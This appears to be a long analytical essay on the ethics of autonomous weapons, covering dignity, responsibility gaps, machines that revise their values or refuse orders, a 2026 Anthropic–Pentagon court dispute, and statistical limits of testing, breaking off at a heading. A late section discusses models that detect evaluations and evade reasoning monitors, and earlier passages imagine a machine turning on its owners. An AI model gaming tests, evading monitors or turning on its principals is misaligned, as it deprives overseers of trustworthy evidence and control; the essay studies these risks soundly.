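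Suppose that 90 soldiers in a company of 100 fire only for the right reasons, and the other 10 fire out of hatred. Replacing them all with machines that choose the same targets would remove 10 bad motives and 90 good ones. This is an improvement only if killing out of hatred is much worse than killing without any reason, so someone who thinks the two are equally bad should prefer to keep the soldiers.

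The premise that the machine decides whom to kill is also open to question. A commander who sends a weapon to stop a gun crew from shelling a town has a good reason for the attack. If the weapon is only her tool, like a rifle, then she kills for the right reason.

### Respect for an enemy

Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) considers both possibilities, starting from Thomas Nagel's argument that the rules of war rest on respect for the people one fights. Nagel thought that whatever we intentionally do to someone must be aimed at him as a person, and that he should be able to recognise himself as its object. A soldier who shoots at a gunner because the gunner is firing at him can meet this standard, but an army that bombs the gunner's children to break his spirit does not. For Sparrow, even asking whether someone is a civilian acknowledges that they are a person who may have a right not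 to be attacked.

If an autonomous weapon is an agent, this relationship seems to be missing. Sparrow writes that, in a sense, nobody decides whether the target should live or die. But if the weapon is a tool, the relationship is between its targets and the officer who launches it. She may not know who they are, but the same is true of an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates. Sparrow thinks at least some weapons now in development are better understood as tools. He adds that this becomes harder to believe the more the weapons' advocates praise them for making complex decisions alone.

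He then argues that using a particular weapon can be disrespectful in itself. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Convention partly determines what counts as mutilation. Sparrow thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone shows profound disrespect for the value of a human life. Since convention also partly determines what respect requires, he concludes that using these weapons is disrespectful, and that this is enough to justify a ban. This also answers the objection that a missile kills in the same way whether a pilot or a machine launches it, because the method of killing can express contempt even when the death is no worse.

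Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes the case much weaker than critics might like. It also makes the machine's own reasons irrelevant, because whether a robot is an insulting weapon would depend on how people see it and not on how well it understands why surrender matters. Even a mindless robot would stop being insulting if people got used to it.

Other writers base the objection on something more permanent. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a blog post on human dignity, quotes Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who argue that anyone who programs a robot to kill people treats rational beings as mere objects. Kant's rule, which this argument resembles, forbids using people merely as a means, and a weapon that destroys a gun crew to stop it from shelling a town does not use the crew as a means. A bullet cannot see a person as more than an object either, so the question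 is how the people who send the weapon regard its targets.

Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, suggests that the machine's lack of consciousness is what really troubles people. He imagines a weapon that does everything it can to avoid killing, even at great risk of being destroyed. It would take more account of human life than an exhausted soldier might, but he doubts that this would satisfy Heyns. The remaining objection is that a being with no experiences would decide the fate of beings who have them, and that nobody would have to live with the decision. Haiden concludes that the most prominent arguments fail to show that this must violate anyone's dignity. Semler allows that certain decisions may be ones only conscious moral agents should make, but she insists that someone has to argue for it.

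### Kahn and Dean on dignity

The philosopher Leonard Kahn accepts that autonomous weapons can threaten human dignity, but thinks dignity sometimes requires their use. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, he describes an officer fighting a just war who needs to capture a position. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, while some highly advanced autonomous weapons would distinguish civilians from fighters very accurately. Kahn thinks the officer may send the weapons, and must send them if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale abuses against civilians. Even if a well-disciplined company were available, he thinks the officer should choose the weapons if they were better at sparing civilians and there were no reason against them.

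Kahn's standard for basic respect is mostly about behaviour. An attack must be militarily necessary, distinguish fighters from civilians, not target civilians, and keep incidental harm to them as low as possible. A machine that behaved as a responsible soldier would could therefore meet the standard, whatever happened inside it.

Kahn takes the worry about contempt seriously. Nobody minds if a university sends a robot to exterminate the rats in a derelict building, so sending a robot to kill people might suggest that they are vermin too. To weigh this against civilian lives, he distinguishes two levels of dignity. Torture, rape and enslavement violate basic dignity because they badly damage a person's ability to direct their own life, and so does failing to protect civilians. Expressing contempt for enemy soldiers violates only non-basic dignity, because it does not itself damage this ability.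 In his view, basic dignity takes priority, so the officer should send the machines.

Kahn admits that he states this priority rather dogmatically. It implies that even a small improvement in protecting civilians could justify any amount of contempt for the soldiers. An opponent could insist that killing people like vermin belongs on the same list as torture, but Kahn's test makes this hard to maintain, because a soldier killed by a robot loses no more of his life than one killed by a pilot.

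Richard Dean (2023), responding directly to Sparrow, doubts that public revulsion is as widespread as Sparrow assumes. In a 2013 survey that Sparrow relies on, 55% of people opposed autonomous weapons, but the survey did not ask why. In a 2021 survey, about 61% opposed them, and two-thirds of those opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill. So only about 40% of the whole sample gave the kind of reason Sparrow needs.

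Dean nevertheless grants the revulsion for the sake of argument and asks how much it should count. Purves and Jenkins had replied to Sparrow that ethicists should not defer to public attitudes that lack a sound moral basis. Dean thinks this goes too far. If an enemy believed that copper contaminates the soul and begged us not to use copper bullets, we would have some reason to use other bullets that worked equally well, even if we thought the belief was superstition. But if copper bullets would end the war sooner and with much less suffering, we should use them. Similarly, in a society that considers it rude to touch strangers with the left hand, one should still use both hands to pull a stranger out of a burning car. Dean thinks respecting conventions matters because it is a way of respecting people, and that saving their lives is usually a more important way.

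Both Kahn and Dean therefore think that saving civilian lives can outweigh the insult of sending a machine. But if a machine judges only as well as a human and saves no additional civilians, it lacks this benefit to outweigh either the insult or the objection from right reasons. Someone who accepts either objection should then prefer the human, unless the machine has some other advantage, such as keeping the attacker's soldiers out of danger.

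### Schwarz on deliberation

The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that moral reasoning in war is a kind of deliberation that machines cannot replicate. She developed part of this view with Neil Renic in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023). It opens with the philosopher Günther Anders writing to Claude Eatherly, a former American pilot who felt immense guilt over his fairly minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima. Anders feared that, through technology, people could be used "like screws in a machine" in acts whose effects they could not imagine and would not approve of if they could.

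In a passage that Haiden quotes, Renic and Schwarz say the threat to dignity comes from "the moral character of the targeting process", not the weapon's physical effects. An autonomous weapon turns a person into data and uses statistics to decide whether to attack. Renic and Schwarz argue that it cannot recognise everything that affects whether someone is morally liable to be killed. It also has no conception of itself as a subject or of its relation to the person it is attacking.

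The claim that a machine would miss relevant facts does not apply to a machine that always reaches the right verdict. Schwarz's more distinctive idea is that a decision to kill should involve real moral thought about the person who will die. On McMahan's view, for example, the decision-maker would have to think about how far that person is responsible for the threat they pose. A system that merely matched the person to a pattern would not be doing this, even if the pattern never led it to the wrong person.

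The most serious reply is that soldiers often don't deliberate about liability before they kill either. Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised human who sees the world accurately, understands it rationally, is immune to negative emotions and reliably acts on what he thinks. He cites decades of psychological research to show that no such person exists. A frightened soldier who shoots at a movement in a doorway has not deliberated about anyone's liability. If every killing in war requires such deliberation, many killings by humans don't meet the requirement.

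Schwarz could accept that conclusion, since nobody had replaced Eatherly with a robot. She could also say that the frightened soldier falls short of a standard that humans can meet but a machine never could. Sparrow similarly argues that we can reasonably expect soldiers to obey the laws of war perfectly because they have the power and freedom to do so.

But this answer assumes that machines cannot deliberate. The robot Semler describes would weigh competing reasons and change its decision in response to them, which is a large part of what people do when they deliberate. If Schwarz thinks deliberation also requires consciousness, she needs to explain what consciousness adds. If she thinks it requires only a conception of oneself and of other people, it is not obvious that machines cannot have one.

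Requiring a human to approve each attack does not guarantee deliberation either. Erskine describes the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun that can find and shoot people by itself. Its makers later added a safeguard that requires an operator to enter a password and give the command to fire. But people tend to accept a computer's recommendation without looking for evidence against it. An operator who does this fires because the computer recommended it, without considering what the person has done or whether he is trying to surrender. If the right reasons matter, the operator needs enough time and information to consider them.

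## Whether an AI could be free to reject its criteria

A machine that could weigh the reasons for and against an attack might also question the criteria its makers gave it. It might conclude, for example, that sparing soldiers who surrender is a mistake because some of them escape and fight again. Bellaby argues that giving a weapon the freedom to reject its criteria would be dangerous, and that withholding that freedom causes a different problem.

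### Bellaby's dilemma

A machine acts autonomously, in Bellaby's terms, if it works without supervision inside a framework that people chose for it. It has autonomy only if it can also examine that framework and replace it, which is roughly what moral autonomy means. He thinks neither kind of machine belongs in a weapon:

1. If its programming binds the machine, it is not a full moral agent, so people must answer for its killings. But a machine that learns will make choices that nobody programmed directly, so those people answer for decisions they cannot control.
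2. If the machine can revise its values, it may reject its makers' criteria, which makes it too unpredictable to arm.

Bellaby decides who answers for a bound machine by asking who owed the victims a duty of care, who knew or should have known what might happen, and whose actions helped cause it. He thinks programmers bear some responsibility, but the commanders and politicians who chose to use the weapon bear most of it. Sharing responsibility does not reduce it, because each of them could be responsible for the whole harm. A commander might therefore deserve punishment for an unjustified killing as if she had carried it out herself, even though she could not have predicted or prevented it.

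Bellaby's argument about the free machine includes a regress. To revise a value, the machine needs a standard for judging it. If the programmers make that standard permanent, they have still bound the machine. If the machine can revise the standard too, it needs a further standard, which must also be open to revision, and so on without end.

He also worries that an impartial machine would have no loyalty to its own side. It might calculate that killing its owners would cause less harm overall. It might even weigh deaths outside the war, from hunger, disease and global warming.

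### Who answers for a bound machine

Sparrow's 2007 article on the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers gives the best-known version of the responsibility problem. He thought that as a machine becomes more autonomous, people become less responsible for what it does. The responsibility gap arises with machines between simple tools and full moral agents, which are independent enough to relieve their designers and commanders of responsibility but not capable enough to bear it. Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so armies should not use such machines. Building a machine that could suffer punishment would not help, because its life would then have moral value, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would no longer be a moral gain.

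Bellaby disagrees with Sparrow about the responsibility gap. He thinks plenty of people are responsible but lack the control that should go with responsibility.

Simpson and Müller accept that responsibility gaps exist. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys in England murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If their parents could not have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for it. But an army that arms a nearly autonomous robot is more like an adult who lets a learner drive alone, and the fact that the learner can almost drive does not excuse the adult.

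Simpson and Müller do find a narrower gap, in blame. If engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, nobody is to blame for the deaths, because a bridge strong enough to survive would have used up resources needed elsewhere. They think the same could be true of a robot that occasionally malfunctions and kills a civilian, provided that it puts civilians at less risk than human soldiers would and its makers have reduced that risk as far as the technology allows. The makers may still owe compensation, but they don't deserve punishment.

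This is a good answer to Bellaby's claim that commanders would deserve punishment for deaths they could not prevent, but it fits accidents better than it fits Sparrow's aircraft, which chose to bomb the soldiers. When a well-trained human soldier commits a war crime that his officer could not have foreseen, a court can at least try the soldier. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests punishing the robot in a case like Sparrow's. It argues that useful military robots will need "machine guilt", an internal state that records a wrong act and its seriousness and makes the robot correct whatever led to it. Blame from people would trigger this state, but the robot would feel no pain. This could prevent a second massacre, though relatives of the dead might reasonably think that correcting a robot does not punish it.

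The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) argues that people who act together can be jointly responsible for the result. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, and a drone films him. Analysts study the footage, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each contributes to an end that they all share, so Miller holds them jointly responsible for the man's death, not just for their own parts in it. He thinks armies can close gaps in responsibility by designing jobs carefully. If an analyst's job is to check the machine's choice of target, the analyst becomes answerable for failing to check it.

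This works only if people can still intervene. Miller would ban weapons that nobody can override after activating them. He would allow some weapons that choose their own targets, as long as a human can stop them, perhaps even against a mass air attack too fast for anyone to assess each plane. He also does not think unpredictability rules out every weapon that learns. The behaviour of a small, short-range weapon may be predictable enough if it cannot learn during a mission and civilians left the area long ago.

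Nathan Wood (2026) argues that people can control even a weapon they cannot call back. A thermostat adjusts the heating while its owner is out, but it still does what she set it to do. Similarly, an officer can control a weapon that hunts tanks but sometimes mistakes a bulldozer for one. She can keep it away from building sites, limit how long it operates, or send it out at night, when civilian vehicles are parked. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, she has taken a known risk, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing.

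Wood calls a machine used this way "will-extending". People using a "will-offloading" system are tempted to stop deciding for themselves. An officer who approves whatever targets a computer recommends may have less real control than one who carefully sets limits for an autonomous weapon, even though she gives every order to fire. Wood's argument excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, because the officer could no longer rely on what she knew about them at launch.

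Like Burri's reply to the codifiability objection, Wood's argument is strongest for a weapon with a narrow task and a short life. Holding the officer responsible is fair in that case. But an officer who orders a machine to defend a whole valley for a month has decided much less in advance. The more judgment the machine needs, the less its settings determine whom it kills, and the closer the case is to the one that worries Bellaby.

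A machine that cannot reject its criteria could still have good ones. If its makers gave it the right rule about surrender, its inability to abandon that rule would protect prisoners.

### Whether everything must be open to revision

Few people could pass Bellaby's test for autonomy. It requires a machine to be able to rewrite "even the most basic of assumptions", and people also reason from commitments they cannot give up at will.

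The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whom Bellaby cites on autonomy, faced a similar regress in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He argued that people have desires about their desires. For example, an addict may want a drug and also want to be free of that craving. This seems to raise the question of whether he wants the second desire, and so on. Frankfurt answered that the regress stops when a person identifies wholeheartedly with one of his desires. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that stopping there is arbitrary, because nothing gives the last desire any special authority.

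Frankfurt later put more weight on what people care about. When Martin Luther refused to renounce his writings, he is supposed to have said that he could do no other. He was physically able to recant, but he could not bring himself to, and he did not wish to be someone who could. Frankfurt called this volitional necessity. He thought it could be compatible with autonomy and even part of it, because the limit comes from the person's own commitments. An addict's craving also limits him, but he may wish he didn't have it.

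A machine might similarly be unable to bomb prisoners and, on reflection, not want to change. By Bellaby's standard it would be bound, but by Frankfurt's it might be acting on its own values. But its makers could have installed both the inability and the approval of it. Frankfurt thought it does not matter how people acquire their commitments, but many philosophers disagree, because a hypnotist could also produce a commitment. Parents also shape what their children care about, though children later meet other people who give them reasons to reconsider. A machine that had encountered only its makers' arguments would have a weaker claim to call its values its own than one that had considered serious objections and kept them.

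Otto Neurath's account of how people revise their beliefs offers another way to stop the regress. He compared them to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea and can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. A machine could likewise use its concern for suffering to criticise its idea of military necessity, and later do the reverse. It would need neither a permanent foundation nor an endless series of standards. Reflective equilibrium works in much the same way.

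Neurath's ship could still lose all its original planks after enough repairs. Similarly, a machine that revised one value at a time might eventually stop protecting prisoners, although every step had seemed reasonable. Bellaby is therefore right to fear a weapon that could revise all its values, even if his regress argument does not show that such a weapon is impossible.

His dilemma leaves out intermediate machines such as The Gradient's robot, which can correct its ideas about who is a combatant but has no general power to choose its purposes. Simpson and Müller suggest that a machine remains at a lower level of autonomy, where people are still responsible for it, as long as it cannot revise the ends its programmers set. Engineers could therefore try to make a few commitments permanent, such as sparing anyone who surrenders, and let the machine revise how it recognises a surrender. But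 a machine that defined surrender too narrowly could still break the commitment without rejecting it.

### Would an impartial machine change sides?

In worrying about loyalty, Bellaby conflates impartiality with minimising deaths. Suppose 200 soldiers are defending a town against 2,000 invaders who want to seize it. A machine that aimed only to minimise deaths might help the invaders if killing the 200 would end the fighting sooner. But another machine could give every life equal weight and still accept that people may defend themselves against an unjust attack. It would side with the defenders because the attack was unjust, regardless of anyone's nationality.

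The second machine would help its own army only when that army was in the right. If its owners were the invaders, it would refuse to fight or might even turn on them. On McMahan's view, the refusal would be correct, though a general would call such a machine unreliable. Changing sides is harder to defend, because a machine that had misjudged which side was in the right would be killing the people who trusted it. An army could reasonably want a machine that declines to fight without wanting one that might attack its own troops.

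In some cases, both sides may still have equally good claims, or the machine may be unable to determine who is right. It would then need some way to choose, and the obvious default is to hold fire. That would make it a poor weapon in an unclear war, but it wouldn't mean that its criteria were bad.

### Refusing an order

Bellaby argues that a soldier, unlike a bound machine, always has the option of refusing an order. Under customary law, as Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck describe it, every combatant has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order. Miller similarly says that a drone operator should not fire if the attack would be unlawful, whatever the commander wants.

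In 1956, Israeli border police at Kafr Qasim shot dozens of Arab villagers who were coming home from work and did not know about a new curfew. The police had orders to shoot anyone found outside. Some officers in nearby villages had the same orders but let people go home. The court that convicted several of the killers said that a manifestly unlawful order has something like a "black flag" flying above it.

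The officers who let the villagers pass only needed to recognise that the order conflicted with a rule they already had, and to give that rule priority over their commander. A machine could likewise be free to disobey its commander without being free to reject its criteria, such as the ban on killing prisoners. Arkin's ethical governor already blocks attacks that violate its prohibitions.

The harder cases are orders that are lawful but wrong, or unlawful but not obviously so. McMahan's view implies that a soldier should refuse to fight in an unjust war even if each attack he carries out is legal. Armies that recognise conscientious objection let some people refuse military service, but seldom let a soldier decide which lawful orders to follow. Claude's constitution takes an intermediate position. Claude may refuse, as a conscientious objector, to help with something it judges sufficiently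 unethical, but it should not use deception or sabotage, or resist retraining. A weapon under the same rules could openly refuse to attack, but could not pretend that its missile had failed.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, a dispute over who may refuse a military use of AI reached the American courts. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, and the company had also built safeguards into the models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, ordered officials in January to put "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such terms, and the company refused.

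Fortune reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company could not "in good conscience" agree. His stated reason for opposing autonomous weapons was mainly reliability, although his wording sounds like a moral objection to machines that kill. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal* reports that he thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. Amodei also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to improve their reliability. His objection to mass surveillance was more a matter of principle, because he considered it incompatible with democratic values.

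Reliability and morality overlap here. Amodei also wrote, in a passage that Fortune quotes, that without proper oversight AI systems could not be relied on to show the "critical judgment" of professional troops. That judgment presumably includes knowing whom not to shoot, and it can be immoral to supply a weapon that lacks it. But the statement does not imply that an AI could never acquire it. Amodei's position therefore lends some support to the view that present systems are unfit to make lethal decisions, but it does not support the claim that every possible AI must have an alien morality or no morality.

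Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the department wanted to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Common Dreams. Its demand was about who should decide how AI is used. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". A soldier who refused only unlawful orders could accept an "any lawful use" clause, but Anthropic also wanted to exclude some uses that the law might allow.

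In March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal. Bot Mutiny reports that officials cited Anthropic's refusal to permit all lawful uses and its ability to change Claude's safeguards and model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They also noted that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a secret operation abroad. One official wrote that this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote off switch for Claude.

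Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one of the government's designations. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) replied for the America First Policy Institute that the court had paid too little attention to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

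On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The relevant law covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product so that it fails to work as needed. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that its motives were irrelevant. Even without an off switch, the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department cannot keep using an old one for ever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about subversion and deceit, not a supplier that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

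On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree.

Henderson's distinction between open refusal and sabotage resembles the one in Claude's constitution. But the majority identified a problem that open refusal does not solve. Whoever trains a machine's values can also change them, so an army that buys a machine with a conscience depends on the company that supplies it. An army that trained the machine itself would avoid this dependence, but it could then remove the machine's readiness to refuse unlawful orders. Commanders of the officers near Kafr Qasim could threaten or replace them, but could not directly change their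 consciences before the operation.

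## What would count as good enough, and how it could be shown

Before an army could trust a machine with lethal decisions, it would have to settle how good those decisions must be. The machine might have to do at least as well as the average soldier, at least match the best human decision available, or obey the law in every case its makers can foresee. Some people would not let a machine make these decisions however well it performed.

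The same machine can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose, using invented figures, that frightened troops wrongly kill someone in 1 of every 100 engagements, a careful drone crew in 1 of every 1,000, and a machine in 1 of every 500. The machine does better than the troops but worse than the crew, and it still wrongly kills someone in 2 of every 1,000 engagements.

### The average soldier

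Arkin would accept a machine that did better than the average soldier. Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019), in *The Future of War*, quote him as writing that thousands of years of slaughtered civilians make him pessimistic about reforming human behaviour, but optimistic that robots could do better. Armies already send average soldiers to war, so a machine that improved on them would save lives even if far from perfect. Anyone who refused to use it would have to justify the civilian deaths it could have prevented.

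In a post on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Erich Riesen argues for developing autonomous weapons. He thinks a machine is good enough if it follows the laws of war as well as human-operated drones do on average. It need not do better, because it would also protect the drones' operators. Strawser argued in 2010 that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk, and so should use drones when they work as well as piloted aircraft. Riesen extends this principle to psychological and moral risk, because an operator in Nevada is safe from enemy fire but can still suffer trauma or be to blame for a wrongful death.

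Riesen thinks it is better to spread such blame than to concentrate it. He imagines a decision about whether to launch a drone strike on a house containing three terrorists and three civilians. One commander could decide alone, or a panel of 11 ethicists, civilians and commanders could vote. Even if both were equally likely to decide correctly, he would prefer the panel, because he thinks blame is like pain, and it is better for a hundred people to feel one unit of pain each than for one person to feel a hundred. An autonomous weapon would similarly spread the blame for its mistakes among designers, testers and regulators.

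But blame may not divide this way. On Bellaby's view of shared responsibility, if a panel votes for a wrongful strike, several people could be fully guilty instead of one. Riesen also says that spreading responsibility will not change how the weapon behaves. Engineers might even test the weapon less carefully if each expected only a small share of the blame.

His other argument is about enemy soldiers and civilians. Because an army risks only equipment when it sends a machine, it could require stronger evidence about a target before the machine fires than it requires of a soldier, or equip the machine to disable people without killing them. The engineer John Canning hopes to build a machine that targets weapons instead of people. A civilian who carried a rifle for protection would lose the rifle, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot him. Like Eggert's, this argument seems to support a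 stricter standard than Riesen's own.

Riesen thinks these are strong reasons not to ban the weapons now, but he doesn't claim that they outweigh every objection to using them.

### The best available human decision

The average human is a poor comparison for the machine if someone better is available. If a drone crew could watch a house for an hour and consult a lawyer, the family inside has little reason to care that the machine would do better than an exhausted platoon. The law supports this view, because the duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon. Kahn comes close to this standard when he argues that an officer should send whichever force would better spare civilians.

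In some situations this standard is easier to meet than Arkin's. If the only troops available would probably attack civilians, as in Kahn's example, a mediocre machine might pass. An army could also lower the standard by neglecting its soldiers' training. A fair comparison would therefore include the decisions humans could have made if the army had prepared reasonably. It would also include decisions by people who use machines for advice, if they have time to check the advice before acting.

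### The law in every foreseeable case

Umbrello and colleagues call an autonomous weapon ethical if it follows the laws of war and its rules of engagement. They would ban every other kind and replace human soldiers with the ethical ones. Like Arkin, they think machines would be free of the emotions behind many atrocities, and they add that machines don't lose accuracy during long battles. They also adopt Joseph Nadeau's claim that people can reason logically only in very limited situations.

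A standard of full compliance fits the law, under which a soldier who has spared 999 prisoners still may not shoot the next one. A machine could meet this standard and still kill the wrong person, because the law judges attackers by what they knew or should have known.

However, Umbrello and colleagues set aside the question of whether anyone can build a machine that complies. Nadeau's claim also creates a problem for them, because people who reason so badly would write the machine's rules. Another of their arguments conflicts with their own standard. They suggest that autonomous weapons could help replace nuclear deterrence, and imagine a state threatening to send a swarm to poison an enemy's streams and burn its farms. A machine that obeyed the laws of war would not carry out such an attack.

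A manufacturer could meet the standard for "foreseeable" cases by foreseeing very few of them, so someone independent would have to write the list. The machine would also have to detect situations outside the list and respond to them safely, for example by holding fire.

### Exclusion whatever the performance

The ICRC and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In August, the ICRC (2026) proposed treaty wording that would prohibit "in all circumstances" any such weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". No test result could exempt a weapon from this rule.

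In its earlier recommendations, the ICRC (2022) justified the rule by ethical considerations and by the need to protect civilians and fighters who are out of the fight. A machine that reliably recognised surrender would do much to address the need for protection, but not the ethical concerns.

Eberechukwu Owuamanam, a Jesuit who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, relies more heavily on the ethical reason in his guest post on the ICRC's blog. He argues that a decision to end a life requires a conscience, and that talk of "acceptable risk" can hide what is at stake. He compares autonomous weapons with poison, which he says states banned because nobody who uses it can predict whom it will kill. That comparison works only for unpredictable machines. His other precedent is more useful because it also applies to accurate weapons. In 1995, states banned lasers designed to blind people, before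 such weapons had spread, and the ban covers even a laser that would blind only enemy soldiers.

A flat ban also has a practical advantage, because nobody has to agree on an acceptable error rate or trust a government's secret test results. But if the machines really would kill fewer civilians, a ban would mean more civilian deaths. Whether it would still be justified depends largely on the objections about standing and dignity, which no test can settle.

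The ICRC's ban would still allow autonomous weapons to attack "military objectives by nature", which include tanks but not a house that becomes a target only because fighters are using it. Most tanks have crews, so a machine that selects a tank usually selects people to kill. Someone who thinks no machine has the standing to make that choice should want a wider ban.

### What a perfect test record shows

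Anyone who would accept a good enough machine needs evidence about how it performs. Suppose testers run 3,000 independent trials, and the machine never kills anyone wrongly. If its true rate of wrongful killing is *p* per engagement, the probability of this result is

(1 − *p*)^3000.

This equals 5% when *p* is about 1 in 1,000. A machine with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect record, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

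But an army might use the machine in 20,000 engagements, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would then mean about 20 wrongful killings. The test can't rule out a rate that high, though the true rate may be lower. To reduce the limit to one expected wrongful killing in 20,000 engagements, the testers would need about 60,000 trials without a wrongful killing. One wrongful killing in the original 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

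Someone also has to decide what rate is acceptable. Riesen calls this a tolerance level and thinks an international body that set it too high would be to blame for the extra deaths. To set it at the average soldier's rate, an army would need to know how often its soldiers kill wrongly. The US Army survey from Iraq does not provide that figure, because it covered attitudes and the mistreatment that respondents admitted to.

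The testers must also know which killings are wrongful. This is fairly easy to judge if the victims had clearly surrendered. It is much harder for proportionality, where respected experts set limits that differ by a factor of ten. A test could show that a machine applies a limit consistently and stays within the range of expert opinion, but not that its limit is the right one.

### Why the battlefield may be worse

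The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the machine will meet in war. Suppose a machine has learned to recognise surrender mainly by raised hands, and kills half of those who surrender in any other way. If only three of the 3,000 trials include such a person, the machine has a one in eight chance of a perfect record. If such people appear in 1 of every 50 real engagements, it will wrongly kill about 200 of them in 20,000 engagements, ten times the limit the test seemed to establish.

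The enemy can also adapt after the test. Fighters who discover that the machine never attacks ambulances may start traveling in them. If the army then loosens the rule about ambulances, the test results no longer apply to the machine it is using.

Independent trials are also hard to arrange. The 3,000 trials might consist of 30 scenarios, each repeated 100 times with small changes. If a fault appears in every version of a scenario or in none, the testers have in effect run only 30 trials, and their 95% limit is almost 1 in 10. Testing 3,000 copies of the machine once each would not help, because every copy has the same faults.

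A shared fault also makes wrongful killings more likely to happen together. With independent errors at a rate of 1 in 1,000, an army could expect about 10 to 30 wrongful killings in 20,000 engagements. With a shared fault, the same average could mean a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 2,000. The army would probably see a perfect record for a long time and become more confident in the machine.

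Soldiers can also share faults, such as bad training or a desire for revenge. But they differ enough that one may stop the others, as the pilot Hugh Thompson did at My Lai. An army that used only identical machines would lose this protection, though it could recover some of it by having a differently designed system check each attack and by introducing new machines a few at a time.

### Machines that recognise a test

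A language model may also behave differently in a test because it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a November 2026 report on the model's safety, found more signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings make good test results weaker evidence of good behaviour in war, although they were not about weapons, and a model that detects a test will not necessarily behave worse outside it.

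Suppose a model recognises 95% of the 3,000 trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those, whatever it would do in a real battle. Only the other 150 trials provide evidence about real battles, and a perfect record in 150 trials supports an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 1 in 50. The testers would not know how many trials the model had recognised, so they could not calculate this limit.

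One remedy is to run the machine alongside human crews on real missions and record whom it would have attacked, without letting it fire. This would also give testers more realistic cases. But the model might detect that its choices had no effect, and the missions might include very few surrenders. Arkin's ethical governor cannot detect a test, because it only compares proposed attacks with a list of rules. This is a good reason to put something like it between a language model and a weapon, though the governor would still depend on the evidence it received.

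### The moral Turing test

Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that we could judge whether a machine thinks by seeing whether a questioner can tell its written answers from a person's. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed a moral version, in which the questioner talks to a person and a machine about morality. The machine passes if the questioner cannot reliably tell which is which.

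Allen and colleagues saw that this test gives too much weight to talking well about morality, and that a machine might fail it by being noticeably better than the person. They therefore considered a variant in which judges read descriptions of what a person and a machine did and say which acted less morally. The machine passes if the judges do not choose it significantly more often than the person.

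Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran a modified moral Turing test in 2024. They asked 299 American adults to rate explanations of why various acts were or were not wrong, without telling them that people had written some and GPT-4 the others. The participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every measure, including how trustworthy the writer seemed. Once told that a computer had written some of the explanations, they identified which ones more often than chance would predict. The researchers suggested that participants may have recognized GPT-4's explanations by their quality.

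This was an impressive result for GPT-4, but it is weak evidence that a model could make lethal decisions. A model that explains well why killing prisoners is wrong might still kill them, or might explain equally well why an excessive air strike was justified. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2016 that moral Turing tests are a bad way to certify machines, partly because a machine could pass by deceptive imitation. They thought engineers should instead verify how a system reaches its decisions. Such verification is easier for Arkin's list of prohibitions than for a language model.

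The variant that compares actions would be more useful for weapons, especially if the judges knew the laws of war and what each attacker had known at the time. But even this version compares the machine with whichever people the testers choose, so passing would show little if those people were troops who thought every non-combatant was an insurgent.

### What the United States requires

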